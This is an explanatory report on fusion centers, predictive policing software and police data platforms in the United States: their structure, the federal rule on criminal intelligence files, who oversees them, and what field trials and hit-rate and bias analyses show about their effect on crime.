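# Oversight of Government Data Fusion and Predictive Policing: What the Record Shows

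## Fusion centers, crime prediction and police data platforms

A fusion center is an office where government agencies pool and analyze information about crime and threats. In the United States, a state or large city usually runs it, with federal money and some federal staff. Police also use crime-prediction software, which estimates where offenses will happen or who will commit or suffer violence. They also use data platforms, which let an agency search and link records from many databases at once. All of these systems use much the same information (arrests, calls to the police, tips, license-plate readings), and outsiders seldom see how officers use the results.

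### Origins and structure of fusion centers

State police intelligence bureaus did some of this pooling before 2001, and the attacks of September 11 turned it into a national program. By January 2008 more than 40 centers had opened. The Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers* (2008) names the attacks as the main catalyst. The 9/11 Commission had also called for better coordination among agencies. In *A Summary of Fusion Centers*, the research service spells out the assumptions behind the centers: that intelligence helps prevent attacks, that analysts need a wider range of data than they traditionally used, and that local police are unusually well placed to notice things. A Senate inquiry in 2012 found no clear case of a center helping to disrupt a terrorist plot. The centers do not run terrorism investigations, which are the job of task forces under the FBI, according to Police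 Chief Magazine's *Fusion Centers*.

Congress wrote fusion centers into law in 2007. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines them loosely, as any joint effort by two or more government agencies that combines resources, expertise or information to detect, prevent, investigate and respond to "criminal or terrorist activity". A center that spends most of its time on ordinary crime, such as drugs or burglary, therefore still meets the definition.

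The statute put no one in charge of the network. It required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to support the centers, place its own intelligence officers in them where practicable, and issue guidelines under which each center would publish and follow a privacy policy. A state may refuse the DHS officers. The law also requires an annual report to Congress on what police and emergency crews think of the intelligence they receive, but that report does not check whether the centers act legally.

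There are now 80 fusion centers with more than 3,200 personnel, Mike Sena, president of the National Fusion Center Association, told a House committee in February 2026. His written statement was filed together with that of Joseph Mabin, a Kansas City police commander (*Written Statement of Joseph Mabin*, 2026). Police managed about three quarters of the centers in 2018, according to DHS's *2018 National Network of Fusion Centers Final Report*. The network cost nearly $337 million that year, 83 percent of which was spent on staff. States paid about $123 million, local governments $92 million and the federal government $118 million.

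Those totals are uncertain. DHS's *2019 National Network of Fusion Centers Final Report* shows a small drop to about $330 million, but fewer federal agencies had supplied their costs. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants cities to leave the network, gives a figure above $400 million, citing a later DHS assessment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has urged the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which distributes the grants, to verify what states report about their fusion center projects.

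The centers' missions have widened too. The Brennan Center for Justice's *DHS at 20* (2022), a critical study from a legal institute at New York University, traces a move from counterterrorism to "all crimes" and then to "all hazards", partly to attract agencies that saw little terrorism in their area. A memo by DHS and NACCHO, *Local Health Department and Fusion Center Collaboration for Advancing Health Security* (2026), now invites local health departments to share alerts and surveillance data with their nearest center. (NACCHO is the association of local health officials.)

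### From a tip to a bulletin

Suppose a guard sees a man photographing railway signals and calls the police. Nextgov's *ODNI releases standards for suspicious-activity reporting* (2008) set out the original steps:

1. The local police record the observation, and a supervisor or expert reviews it.
2. The fusion center compares it with a federal standard and decides whether it has a possible link to terrorism.
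3. If it does, the center shares it with other agencies, including those that the threat would affect.
4. The officers who used the information report back, and correct it where necessary.

*Nationwide SAR Initiative (NSI)*, a 2018 federal slide deck, defines a suspicious activity report as a record of behavior "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or other crime. A trained analyst vets each report, then places it in a shared national repository or in eGuardian, the FBI's parallel system. Much depends on the analyst's judgment because, according to the Brennan Center, DHS training materials listed photography, asking questions and using binoculars as reportable behavior.

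The Brennan Center found that only about 2.3 percent of roughly 100,000 fusion center reports between 2010 and 2017 furthered an FBI investigation or involved someone on the terrorist watch list. In 2018, DHS counted 186 reports that started or advanced an FBI investigation. Centers also vetted 71,558 tips that year, but tips are a separate and broader category, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a success rate. The centers supply many of these figures themselves, and definitions vary. The count of "situational awareness" products fell by 78 percent in one year because DHS stopped counting the output of a single center that had used a broader definition.

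Analysts also write bulletins to warn officers on the street, drawing on suspicious activity reports, federal intelligence and public material such as social media posts. According to Sena's statement, federal officials briefed Bay Area analysts the night before the Super Bowl in February 2026 on rail sabotage threats around the Winter Olympics in Italy, and the analysts quickly sent local police a bulletin on the tactics involved.

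Bulletins can also contain rumors and political claims. For *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa*, Sledge (2026) obtained a Southeast Florida Fusion Center bulletin that drew on right-wing social media accounts. It called the National Lawyers Guild the "legal representative" of antifa and treated inflatable animal costumes as propaganda. Centers do not always verify the information they share. The Brennan Center quotes one fusion center's leader as saying that if staff had to check every item independently, "we would be sharing almost no information".

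### How crime prediction works

Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crimes are likely. The best-known commercial product was PredPol, later Geolitica, which grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles around 2010. It used the type, place and time of recorded crimes. The software divided the map into boxes, each roughly 500 feet across according to the R Street Institute, a think tank, and scored each box with a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. The forecast for a box was its background crime rate plus a boost from each recent offense, which faded as the days passed. Officers received a short list of boxes for the coming shift and patrolled them between calls.

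Risk terrain modeling maps features that tend to go with crime, such as liquor stores, bus stops and vacant buildings, so it can flag a corner where nobody has yet reported an offense. A city might respond by dealing with a vacant building rather than sending a patrol. Hot-spot policing, the older method, sends officers to places where many crimes have already been recorded and uses no forecasting model.

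Person-based prediction software uses police records, such as arrests, to score each person's chance of committing or suffering violence. Chicago's scores ran from 0 to 500. Officers then act on the highest scores, but a score alone does not determine their response, which varies widely. In focused deterrence programs, police pair a warning with offers of social services. In Pasco County, Florida, according to the R Street Institute, deputies made repeated visits, often at night, to people the sheriff's algorithm had flagged, some of them minors.

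Both methods rely on police records, which reflect where officers looked as well as where crime happened. This can create a feedback loop in which police find crime where the software sends them, and the new records lead the software to send them there again.

### How a data platform works

A data platform need not forecast anything. Its main job is to join records that different offices collected for different reasons. Palantir, a US software company whose customers have included fusion centers, sells the most prominent example, and the process runs roughly like this:

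1. Engineers connect the source databases: arrests, dispatch logs, field interviews, license-plate readings, sometimes files from commercial data brokers.
2. The software converts each record into common objects (a person, a car, a phone, an address, an event) and links those that appear together.
3. It merges records that seem to describe the same person.
4. An officer types in a name or part of a license plate and gets back a profile, a map or a web of associates.
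5. The officer decides whether to make a stop, pay a visit or open a case.

Some systems copy all the records into one database, while others leave them where they are and query each database in turn. FEMA's *Preparedness Grants Manual* calls the second approach "federated search" and lists it among the capabilities that fusion centers should evaluate. An error in merging records can attach one person's arrest to another person's profile.

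Police data systems can be large even without a private vendor. The FBI's National Data Exchange reportedly held more than 180 million records by 2015, according to the Brennan Center, and they cover witnesses as well as suspects. Some 2,000 police agencies use a Navy-run exchange that includes traffic stops and parking tickets, so searches of these systems can return people who were never suspected of a crime.

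### 28 CFR Part 23

The main US rule on criminal intelligence files is Part 23 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Justice Department issued it in 1980, after police intelligence units had used their files against unions, protest movements and political opponents. The central test in the *28 CFR Part 23 Regulation* is reasonable suspicion, which is a lower bar than police need for an arrest. A system may hold criminal intelligence on a person only if there are enough facts for a trained officer to see "a reasonable possibility" that the person is involved in a definable crime, and the information is relevant to that crime. Information about political or religious views must meet the same test and relate directly to the crime.

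Staff may share a file only with someone who has both a need and a right to know it for police work, and must log who received it, when and why. They may give an assessment to others when life or property is in imminent danger. They must review every entry within five years and destroy what is misleading, obsolete or unreliable. An entry can stay if a reviewer confirms that it still qualifies and records the reason, and the text sets no limit on renewals, although people often describe the rule as deletion after five years. The Attorney General can waive any of these requirements for a given system.

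Agencies can argue on several grounds that Part 23 does not cover a database. The rule binds only systems that operate with financial support under a 1968 crime-control act, though this limit matters less for fusion centers because FEMA's grant requirements for them include Part 23. *Requirements of 28 Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) Part 23* (2018), a federal guidance document, describes the standards as being for "multijurisdictional" systems, so a department that does not share its database can argue that it is exempt. The regulation's own definitions mention projects that serve a single agency, which weakens that argument.

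The argument with the widest reach is that a raw tip is not criminal intelligence, so the rule's test for criminal intelligence does not apply to it. The rule defines criminal intelligence as information that someone has already evaluated and tied to a reasonably suspected person or organization, and a raw tip has not passed that test. Critics find this circular because it gives people weaker protection when an agency knows less against them. Government lawyers made the argument in their *Reply Re Motion for Summary Judgment and Memorandum in Support* (2016), and the Ninth Circuit accepted the distinction between suspicious activity reports and Part 23 information in *Gill v. DOJ* (2019). The Justice Department had tried to loosen Part 23 itself in 2008 but failed, the Brennan Center reports, against opposition from civil rights groups and associations of police intelligence officials.

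The same reasoning applies to most of what a data platform searches, since arrest reports and dispatch logs are ordinary records. The rule hardly applies to a forecast for a city block, because the forecast names nobody. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Criminal Intelligence Sharing Systems; Policy Clarification* (1999) allows even a covered system to include entries on people who are not under reasonable suspicion, if the entries help to identify a suspect or are relevant to the suspect's crimes.

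Accepting the rule also does not guarantee compliance. The California State Auditor's *CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* examined a shared gang database whose managers said they followed the federal standard, but found little evidence that they had ensured compliance.

### Who oversees these systems

| Overseer | What it can examine | What it can make an agency do |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Testimony and documents, by subpoena if need be | Obey a new law or live without the money |
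| Inspector general | The agency's records and staff | Usually nothing; it publishes findings and recommendations |
| Internal privacy officer | Plans and documents, often before launch | Little; the officer advises, and answers to the agency's head |
| Court | Evidence in a case that someone with legal standing brings | Stop a practice, delete data, pay damages |
| Data protection authority (common in Europe) | Files and systems, after a complaint or on its own initiative | Correct or delete data, end a use, in some countries pay a fine |
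| Local board | Whatever its ordinance allows | In some cities, forgo a purchase; elsewhere it only advises |
| Press and whistleblowers | Leaks, interviews, public-records requests | Nothing directly |

The United States has no national data protection authority, and fusion centers cross the jurisdictions of the other overseers. A state runs the center, a federal agency supplies staff and data, and each can say the other is responsible. DHS assesses the centers every year but relies largely on what they report about themselves. In the Brennan Center's judgment, the public knows about abuses at the centers almost entirely through leaks and through reporters and researchers, who can file open-records requests but cannot order the centers to do anything.

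Oversight can be judged by whether the overseer found the fault, whether practice changed, and whether the change lasted. The answers often differ. An auditor may describe a problem exactly and see the agency shelve the report, or a city may cancel a product and buy its successor under another name. Such a replacement is a real possibility in predictive policing. The R Street Institute finds that stand-alone predictive policing has largely receded, while SoundThinking, the company that absorbed Geolitica's clients, includes prediction in a wider suite and vendors now talk of "data fusion" and "real-time intelligence". The word "predictive" is still used in government. *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (Kelly, Aslam and Kenin, 2026) covers a DHS "Predictive Intelligence Unit" that feeds information to local police.

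When a program ends after an audit, the timing is only weak evidence that the audit caused it. Programs also end because the money runs out, the analyst who ran them leaves, a new mayor wants distance from them or the vendor is sold. Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, concluded without any scandal that they learned little new from prediction software. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 after a critical review by its inspector general, but the police chief cited the pandemic's strain on the budget. The evidence is stronger when the agency gives the audit's findings as its reason, or when it fixes the specific fault the auditor named and keeps the rest of the program running.

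## Field trials of whether crime prediction reduces crime

Police departments often judge prediction software by whether crime falls after they start using it. Atlanta's police tried PredPol in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8 and 9 percent in those zones and rose in the zones without the software, according to the R Street Institute, and the department then extended it to the whole city. But crime might have fallen in the two zones anyway, or commanders might have sent extra officers there. A randomized trial guards against both problems by choosing at random which districts or days get the forecasts.

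A trial can fail to show a reduction in crime for several reasons. The forecasts may be wrong, officers may ignore them, or patrols may go to the right places and prevent nothing. The result also depends on what the forecasts are compared with. Hot-spot policing already has a good record. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2012 review in which 80 percent of hot-spot programs reported noteworthy falls in crime and disorder. For a department that already maps its crime, the useful test is whether patrols guided by forecasts reduce crime more than patrols guided by those maps.

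### Shreveport: forecasts against ordinary crime maps

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran that test in 2012, in the first published randomized trial of predictive policing. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, evaluated it in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood. The department built its own model, which divided the city into 400-foot squares and estimated each square's chance of at least one property crime in the coming month. The inputs included recent property crime, vandalism, disorder calls, juvenile arrests and the presence of people on probation or parole.

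The department grouped six districts by crime level, and three, chosen at random, received the forecasts. The other three kept using their usual maps of recent crime. Both groups sent officers on overtime to the places their maps showed, so the trial compared forecasting with hot-spot policing. It ran for 29 weeks.

The forecasts were moderately accurate. When analysts checked the model against the second half of 2011, the flagged squares contained 48 percent of property crimes. But the predicted probabilities were far too high. The model gave the highest-risk squares at least a 60 percent chance of a crime within the month, and only about 25 percent of them had one. The flagged squares also changed little from month to month, and officers told RAND's researchers that they already knew where the hot spots were.

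Property crime fell by about 40 offenses per district where officers had forecasts and by about 24 where they had ordinary maps, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 had a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 54, so the forecasts' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from roughly 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more. RAND found no statistical evidence that the forecasts reduced crime, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

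The trial had low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Researchers usually want at least 80 percent. Shreveport's districts averaged only about 50 property crimes a month before the trial, and the monthly count commonly swung by 10 or so in either direction. Over the trial, the forecast districts averaged 5.7 fewer crimes a month than a year earlier, and the others averaged 3.4 fewer. RAND calculated that if this difference of 2.3 crimes were the true effect, a trial of this size would detect it only about 8 times in 100. For the trial to reach 80 percent power, crime in the forecast districts would have had to fall by about 16 offenses a month, or nearly a third, which few police programs of any kind could achieve.

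### Los Angeles and Kent: the algorithm against the analyst

The trials behind PredPol used a different design. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the company's aftershock model with human crime analysts. In three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, the software and an analyst each marked 20 boxes where they expected burglary, car theft or theft from cars. The set that patrols received each day was chosen at random. The same officers worked the same streets under both conditions, and they did not know that the maps, which looked identical, came from two sources. The trial covered 510 division-days between November 2011 and January 2013.

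To measure accuracy without interference from patrols, the researchers scored each set of boxes in one division, Southwest, on days when officers did not receive that set. The software's boxes contained 4.7 percent of crimes and the analyst's 2.1 percent, while randomly placed boxes would have contained about 1 percent. In Kent, England, the software's boxes contained 9.8 percent of crimes in one division and 6.8 percent in the other, compared with 6.8 and 4.0 percent for analysts' boxes. The Kent trial measured only accuracy because police never sent the predictions to officers, yet the R Street Institute counts Kent among the places where the software reduced crime.

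These percentages are shares of all crime. The hit rate, the share of boxes in which a crime followed, was much lower. In Southwest, the software's boxes caught 46 crimes over 117 days, at about 40 boxes a day, which works out to about one crime per hundred boxes. (Reporters later measured hit rates for the company's software in Plainfield, New Jersey.)

The analysts were also fairly easy to beat, since a plain map of the previous week's crime did about as well. The software drew on a full year of records and kept choosing the same places. In Southwest, 62 percent of its boxes were still there 30 days later, compared with 3 percent of the analyst's. Part of its advantage may therefore have come from finding long-lasting hot spots, which a map of the past year's crime would also find. Mohler and colleagues reported comparisons with three-day and seven-day maps, but not with a year-long one.

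Officers logged an average of 617 minutes a day in the software's boxes and 552 in the analysts' boxes, a difference that could be due to chance.

The paper's best-known result is that patrols using the software cut crime by 7.4 percent. That number does not come from comparing software days with analyst days. The researchers fitted a line for each condition:

daily crimes = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

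Here μ is the crime expected in a division with no such patrols, and β is the change in crime with each extra minute of patrol. The estimated β was about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes on software days, which was statistically significant, and about half a crime fewer on analyst days, which was not. Multiplying the software-day estimate by the average patrol time gives 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4 percent of the 58 expected without such patrols.

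The fact that only one of the two slopes is statistically significant does not establish that they differ. The software's advantage is the difference between the slopes, about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes. The paper's standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.7 on that difference, so chance could easily produce it.

The patrol minutes are also a problem, because the trial randomized whose boxes officers received but not how long they spent there. Officers went when they had free time, and a day with many burglaries leaves less of it. Heavy patrol would then coincide with low crime even if the patrols prevented none.

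The simplest comparison shows little sign of a benefit. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of the targeted crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. These counts do not refute the software's estimated advantage over the analysts, because that advantage is about two crimes per division per week, which is hard to detect in counts of this size. The Los Angeles trial is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm reduced crime, although it is good evidence that the algorithm forecast crime better than those analysts did.

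### Financial interests and the study of arrests

Two of the paper's seven authors, George Mohler and P. Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol. Three more sat on the company's board of advisors, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trial. The paper's acknowledgments disclose the company ties.

Such ties matter most where researchers have choices to make. The authors had little room to influence the accuracy scores, which came from counting crimes inside boxes fixed in advance. The 7.4 percent figure depended much more on their judgment, because they chose to model patrol minutes when they could have compared the two kinds of day directly. They then used that figure to project savings of about $17 million a year for Los Angeles, relative to having no box patrols. An independent team should reanalyze the daily data before anyone relies on either number.

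The other evaluators had weaker conflicts of interest. Ratcliffe and colleagues declared that none of them had invested in or taken money from the companies behind the software they used, though one co-author was the deputy commissioner in charge of Philadelphia's patrols. RAND had no product at stake in Shreveport or in its later study of Chicago. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, funded both programs and their evaluations, and RAND still reported that neither program had reduced crime.

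PredPol's founders also took part in the main study of whether the software skews arrests. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared the racial makeup of arrests under the two conditions of the Los Angeles trial. It found no statistically significant evidence of racial bias, according to CPO Magazine's *Does Predictive Policing Really Result in Biased Arrests?*

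The comparison can show only whether the software's boxes led to a different mix of arrests from the analysts' boxes. If both sent officers disproportionately to the same minority neighborhoods, the study would find no difference. The finding is still evidence against the claim that the algorithm made arrests in Los Angeles much more skewed than they already were.

### Philadelphia and Pittsburgh: what officers do with a forecast

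In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues took the forecasts as given and compared ways of responding to them. A program called HunchLab picked three squares, 500 feet on a side, in each police district for one eight-hour shift a day. The researchers randomly divided 20 districts into four groups of five:

- Supervisors told officers about the squares at roll call.
- Officers got the same briefing, and a marked police car patrolled the squares.
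- Officers got the briefing, and plain-clothes officers patrolled in an unmarked car.
- Officers had no access to the software and worked as usual.

The trial targeted property crime for three months in the summer of 2015. The researchers then redrew the groups and targeted violence for three months the following winter. They counted crimes in the squares and in the ring of neighboring squares, because cars could hardly patrol one block without driving around it.

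In the districts without the software, these areas covered about 7 percent of the land and contained 14 percent of property crimes, twice what chance would give. The software might have done better without the trial's constraints. It had to choose three squares even in quiet districts, and it shuffled its top choices slightly because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same block was boring.

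The police cars had no tracking devices, so observers joined 101 shifts to see whether officers followed the plan. At least half of the observed cars spent only about three and a half hours of each eight-hour shift in the target areas.

Property crime was 31 percent lower with marked cars than in the districts that worked as usual. The uncertainty range runs from 73 percent fewer crimes to 78 percent more, so the result was not statistically significant. Briefings and unmarked cars showed no benefit. Recorded violence was higher with marked cars and with briefings alone, but the counts were too small to support firm conclusions.

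Even the favorable result involves few crimes. The target areas in the five comparison districts had 68 property crimes in three months, so a 31 percent fall would have prevented about 20. Forecasting for very small squares and short shifts makes the forecast precise but leaves very few crimes to count. In *Was the pope to blame?* (2020), Taylor and Ratcliffe concluded that low statistical power is harder to fix than researchers had suspected, even in a city with more property crime per resident than Chicago or Los Angeles.

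The marked-car result also provides little evidence about prediction itself, because no group sent a marked car to hot spots from an ordinary map, where a visible patrol might have worked as well. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports on a Pittsburgh trial in which patrols of predicted hot spots produced small but statistically significant reductions in crime. This trial is the best evidence here that a prediction program can reduce crime, but the benefit depended on how officers patrolled. Foot patrols significantly reduced serious violence, while car patrols did not.

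### Chicago: a list of people

Chicago's police tried person-based prediction in March 2013, with a list of 426 people thought to be at high risk of gun violence. The model scored each person by counting the homicide victims among their past co-arrestees and among those people's own co-arrestees, giving more weight to recent links. Officials then adjusted the list by hand, so it was not simply the 426 people with the highest scores.

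The department refused to choose people at random, so Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, built a comparison group from 17,754 people with arrest records and at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled people on the list in age, race, arrests and risk score. This method, propensity score weighting, can only balance traits in the data. Even after weighting, people on the list had higher risk scores than the comparison group, and the researchers tried to correct for this in a further step.

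The list did identify people in greater danger. Over the next year, 0.7 percent of them died by homicide, compared with about 0.36 percent of the 17,754. But homicide was rare even among people on the list, who accounted for only three of the city's 405 homicide victims. Preventing those three deaths would have reduced Chicago's homicides by less than 1 percent.

People on the list were no less likely than similar people to become victims of a shooting or homicide. Homicides across the city were already falling before the list appeared, and they kept falling afterward. When the researchers reran the analysis with false start dates in the preceding months, they found drops at least as large as the one after the real date.

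The only outcome that changed was arrests for shootings. The odds of such an arrest were nearly three times as high for people on the list, although this estimate rests on nine arrests. The department attributed the difference to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. The researchers thought it unlikely that the program had caused more shootings, but they couldn't rule it out because the records gave the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests. Officers apparently used a model designed to estimate who might be killed to decide whom to investigate.

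### Did weak implementation cause the null results?

Defenders of prediction can argue that the trials in Shreveport and Chicago never tested it fairly. RAND's researchers raised this possibility themselves, and their records of what officers did support much of this argument.

Shreveport's plan depended on monthly meetings where commanders would agree on tactics, but the meetings never took place. Officers' hours on the program fell from 1,144 in August to 410 in September, after illness, holidays and a shortage of volunteers. In one district, officers preferred other overtime work, partly because few of the available cars had air conditioning.

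The other two forecast districts, which shared a commander, ran a more organized program with selected officers and a dedicated sergeant. Over the first four months, property crime in these districts was 35 percent lower than in their comparison districts, a statistically significant difference. The trial as a whole did not show the same result.

It would still be hard to credit the forecasts with any difference between the three districts, because all three had the same kind of map. The difference must come from something else, such as supervision, patrol hours or chance. The timing is also hard to explain, because the two districts had their largest advantage in September, when their patrol hours had already fallen from 883 to 364. RAND suggests a delayed effect or ordinary variation, and notes that crime in the two groups had diverged by as much in earlier years. The advantage reversed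 in November and December, while the comparison districts were adding patrols against thefts of holiday presents.

Chicago commanders received a list of names with almost no instructions. The list never came up in more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations that RAND's researchers observed at meetings where commanders answer for crime in their districts. Most districts told officers either to visit people on the list or to make contact if they happened to see them. Only one district had a program of letters and home visits that offered social services. Saunders and colleagues doubted whether any of these efforts amounted to a prevention strategy.

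The reply is stronger for Chicago, since a list can't prevent shootings if nobody decides what to do with it. The model's developers said later versions were far better, with 29 percent of the top 400 people becoming involved in gun violence within 18 months. On the first list, 6.8 percent were shooting victims or were arrested for a shooting within a year. The two figures cover different periods, and if the newer one includes arrests, it could be higher just because officers look for suspects on the list. The city's inspector general later audited the scores.

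Poor implementation is a good reason not to conclude that prediction can never work, but it is not evidence that prediction works. Shreveport had federal money and an enthusiastic team of analysts, and the program still faded within months. Other departments considering a purchase can expect similar trouble unless they have a plan for staffing and supervision.

### What a trial can tell an overseer

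Recent research has not settled whether crime prediction reduces crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates policing in Baltimore, describes comparative studies as few and not comprehensive enough. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists the lack of impact evaluation among the risks of predictive maps and notes that there is little research even on their accuracy. The trials in Shreveport, Los Angeles and Philadelphia all ended by early 2016, so they can't show how well current software forecasts crime.

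These field trials are still useful to a city council or auditor deciding whether to pay for a system. A vendor that claims a fall in crime should be able to name the comparison group, give the uncertainty range and say who analyzed the data. The most informative trial would compare the same patrols, for the same hours, in places chosen by the software and in places chosen from a map of a year's crime. The Shreveport trial came closest to this, but it had too few districts and its patrols were uneven.

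A trial measures average effects on the outcomes its designers chose, so it can miss harm to particular people. Chicago's results cannot show whether any particular one of the 426 people on the list belonged there, or whether a clerical error put someone on it. The researchers found an unplanned use of the list only because they had counted arrests as well as victims and had asked the police about the result.

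The data collected for a trial may also outlast it. Shreveport's officers used to write up street stops on paper cards and file them in a cabinet. For the experiment, the department hired someone to type the cards into a computer and circulated them to officers every day. Seven months produced 786 cards, many of them about people officers had merely thought suspicious. RAND's evaluation measured whether crime fell. An overseer would need other records to learn who searched the entries afterward or whether anyone deleted them.

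## Tests of predictions against recorded crime, and simulations of bias

Checking whether forecasts come true is much easier than running a field trial, because an auditor needs only the old predictions and the crimes that police later recorded. Outsiders have seldom had both, because vendors and police departments rarely release predictions. In 2020, however, reporters found millions of PredPol's predictions on a cloud server with no password.

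### Plainfield's 23,631 predictions

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by the nonprofit technology news outlet The Markup, compared some of these predictions with crime reports from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The software gave Plainfield's police 23,760 predictions between late February and mid-December 2018, about 80 a day. Each specified a 500-foot box, a patrol shift of just over 11 hours and a type of crime.

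The reporters first removed 129 predictions because an officer had visited the box during the shift, which makes a prediction very hard to score. If no crime follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or the officer may have deterred a crime. If the officer finds a crime, it might have gone unrecorded without the visit. Plainfield suited this test because its police hardly used the software, and officials said even the 129 visits were coincidences. Including the removed predictions changed the results very little.

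A prediction counted as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type inside the box during the predicted shift. The reporters enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which favored the software. Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions matched a crime, or less than 0.5 percent. The software combined robbery and aggravated assault, and 32 of its 5,722 predictions for those crimes matched, or 0.6 percent. The rate for burglary was 0.1 percent.

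Unreported crime explains only a little of this. The Markup cites a federal survey in which 41 percent of violent crime victims had told the police. If the same was true in Plainfield, and the unreported crimes happened in the same places as the reported ones, counting them would raise the 0.6 percent to about 1.4 percent. The company, by then called Geolitica, did not respond to the findings.

### Hit rates and base rates

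Plainfield's hit rate could not have been high, because police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, or about one a day, while the software issued 80 boxes a day. Even if the software had placed one box on each crime, the hit rate would have been only about 1.4 percent.

A hit rate therefore needs a comparison, such as the base rate, which here means how often a crime would turn up in a box placed at random. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so a 600-foot box takes up about 0.2 percent of the city. By a rough calculation, about three of the 5,722 robbery and assault boxes would have matched a crime if placed at random, while 32 of the software's boxes did. Random boxes would have caught about four burglaries, and the software caught eight. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the software did far better than chance for robbery and assault and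 perhaps twice as well for burglary. The Markup rated it lower, as "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map".

Doing better than random guesses is easy, though, because crime clusters. In one Seattle study, half of all recorded incidents occurred on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks, so a simple map of last year's robberies would also do much better than chance. The Markup did not report how such a map would have performed in Plainfield, so its test can't show whether the software was better or worse than the map.

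Evidence from other cities is mixed. In the Los Angeles trial, PredPol's boxes beat the analyst's despite a similarly low hit rate. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that in Pittsburgh, a simple moving average of each square's past crime captured more crime than models of PredPol's type. The Pittsburgh study, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, recommends plotting the crime each method captures against the area police would have to patrol. This is a fairer test than the hit rate alone, because any method captures more crime when it flags more of the city.

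The low hit rate still matters for how officers behave inside a box. An officer who arrives in Plainfield expecting a robbery will be wrong more than 99 times in 100, and people there may be harmed as a result. David Weisburd, a criminologist who reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

The same arithmetic applies to lists of people. In an invented example, a city has 400,000 residents, and 0.5 percent of them (2,000) will be involved in a shooting over the next few years. The police draw up a list of 4,000 people that includes 400 of those 2,000.

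| | Involved in a shooting | Not involved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| Not on the list | 1,600 | 394,400 | 396,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 398,000 | 400,000 |

The hit rate is 10 percent, twenty times the base rate. However, 3,600 of the 4,000 people on the list are false positives, and the list misses 1,600 of the 2,000 people it was meant to identify. A vendor and a critic could each accurately quote a different one of these figures.

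Accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, is a worse guide than either. The list classifies 98.7 percent of residents correctly, but an empty list would classify 99.5 percent correctly, because almost nobody is involved in a shooting.

The problem is worse for rarer events. Suppose the same method looks for people involved in something a tenth as common, so there are only 200 to find. If it still identifies a fifth of them and wrongly lists the same proportion of everyone else, it will correctly list 40 people and wrongly list about 3,600, and the hit rate will fall to about 1 percent.

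A city can't judge whether 3,600 mistakes are tolerable without knowing what the police will do with the list. An unnecessary visit from deputies at night does more harm than an unnecessary offer of job training, which wastes some money.

### Who lived in the predicted places

The Plainfield predictions were a small part of the more than 7 million that the reporters found on an open server linked from the Los Angeles police website. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), reported with Gizmodo, another technology news site, covers only predictions for 38 US police agencies that had used the software for at least six months. These 5.9 million predictions date from February 2018 to January 2021.

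The reporters counted the predictions in each census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They then compared the residents of the 5 percent of block groups that had the most predictions to those of the whole jurisdiction. The Markup (2021) found that the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents in at least 84 percent of jurisdictions, and a higher proportion of low-income households in at least 71 percent.

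The 84 percent figure seems to count any jurisdiction where either Black or Latino residents were overrepresented, which would produce a high number even by chance. Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino Neighborhoods* (2021) gives separate figures of 66 percent for Black residents and 55 percent for Latino residents. A more informative figure is that White residents were overrepresented in the most-targeted places in only about 21 percent of jurisdictions.

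The pattern was weak within a typical jurisdiction. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation between a block group's predictions and its share of residents was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for White residents. The reporters thought these figures understated the disparity, because a block group is much bigger than a prediction box. In one mostly White block group in the Northridge area of Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost everyone was Latino. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the trend, in some cases because the predictions fell on shopping-center parking lots in richer, Whiter areas.

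PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said that one department had created duplicate shifts, and that the files for at least 20 others included test predictions the company had generated after those departments stopped using the software. The reporters had already discarded the test predictions, but they kept the duplicates because the department, in Jacksonville, Texas, had received them.

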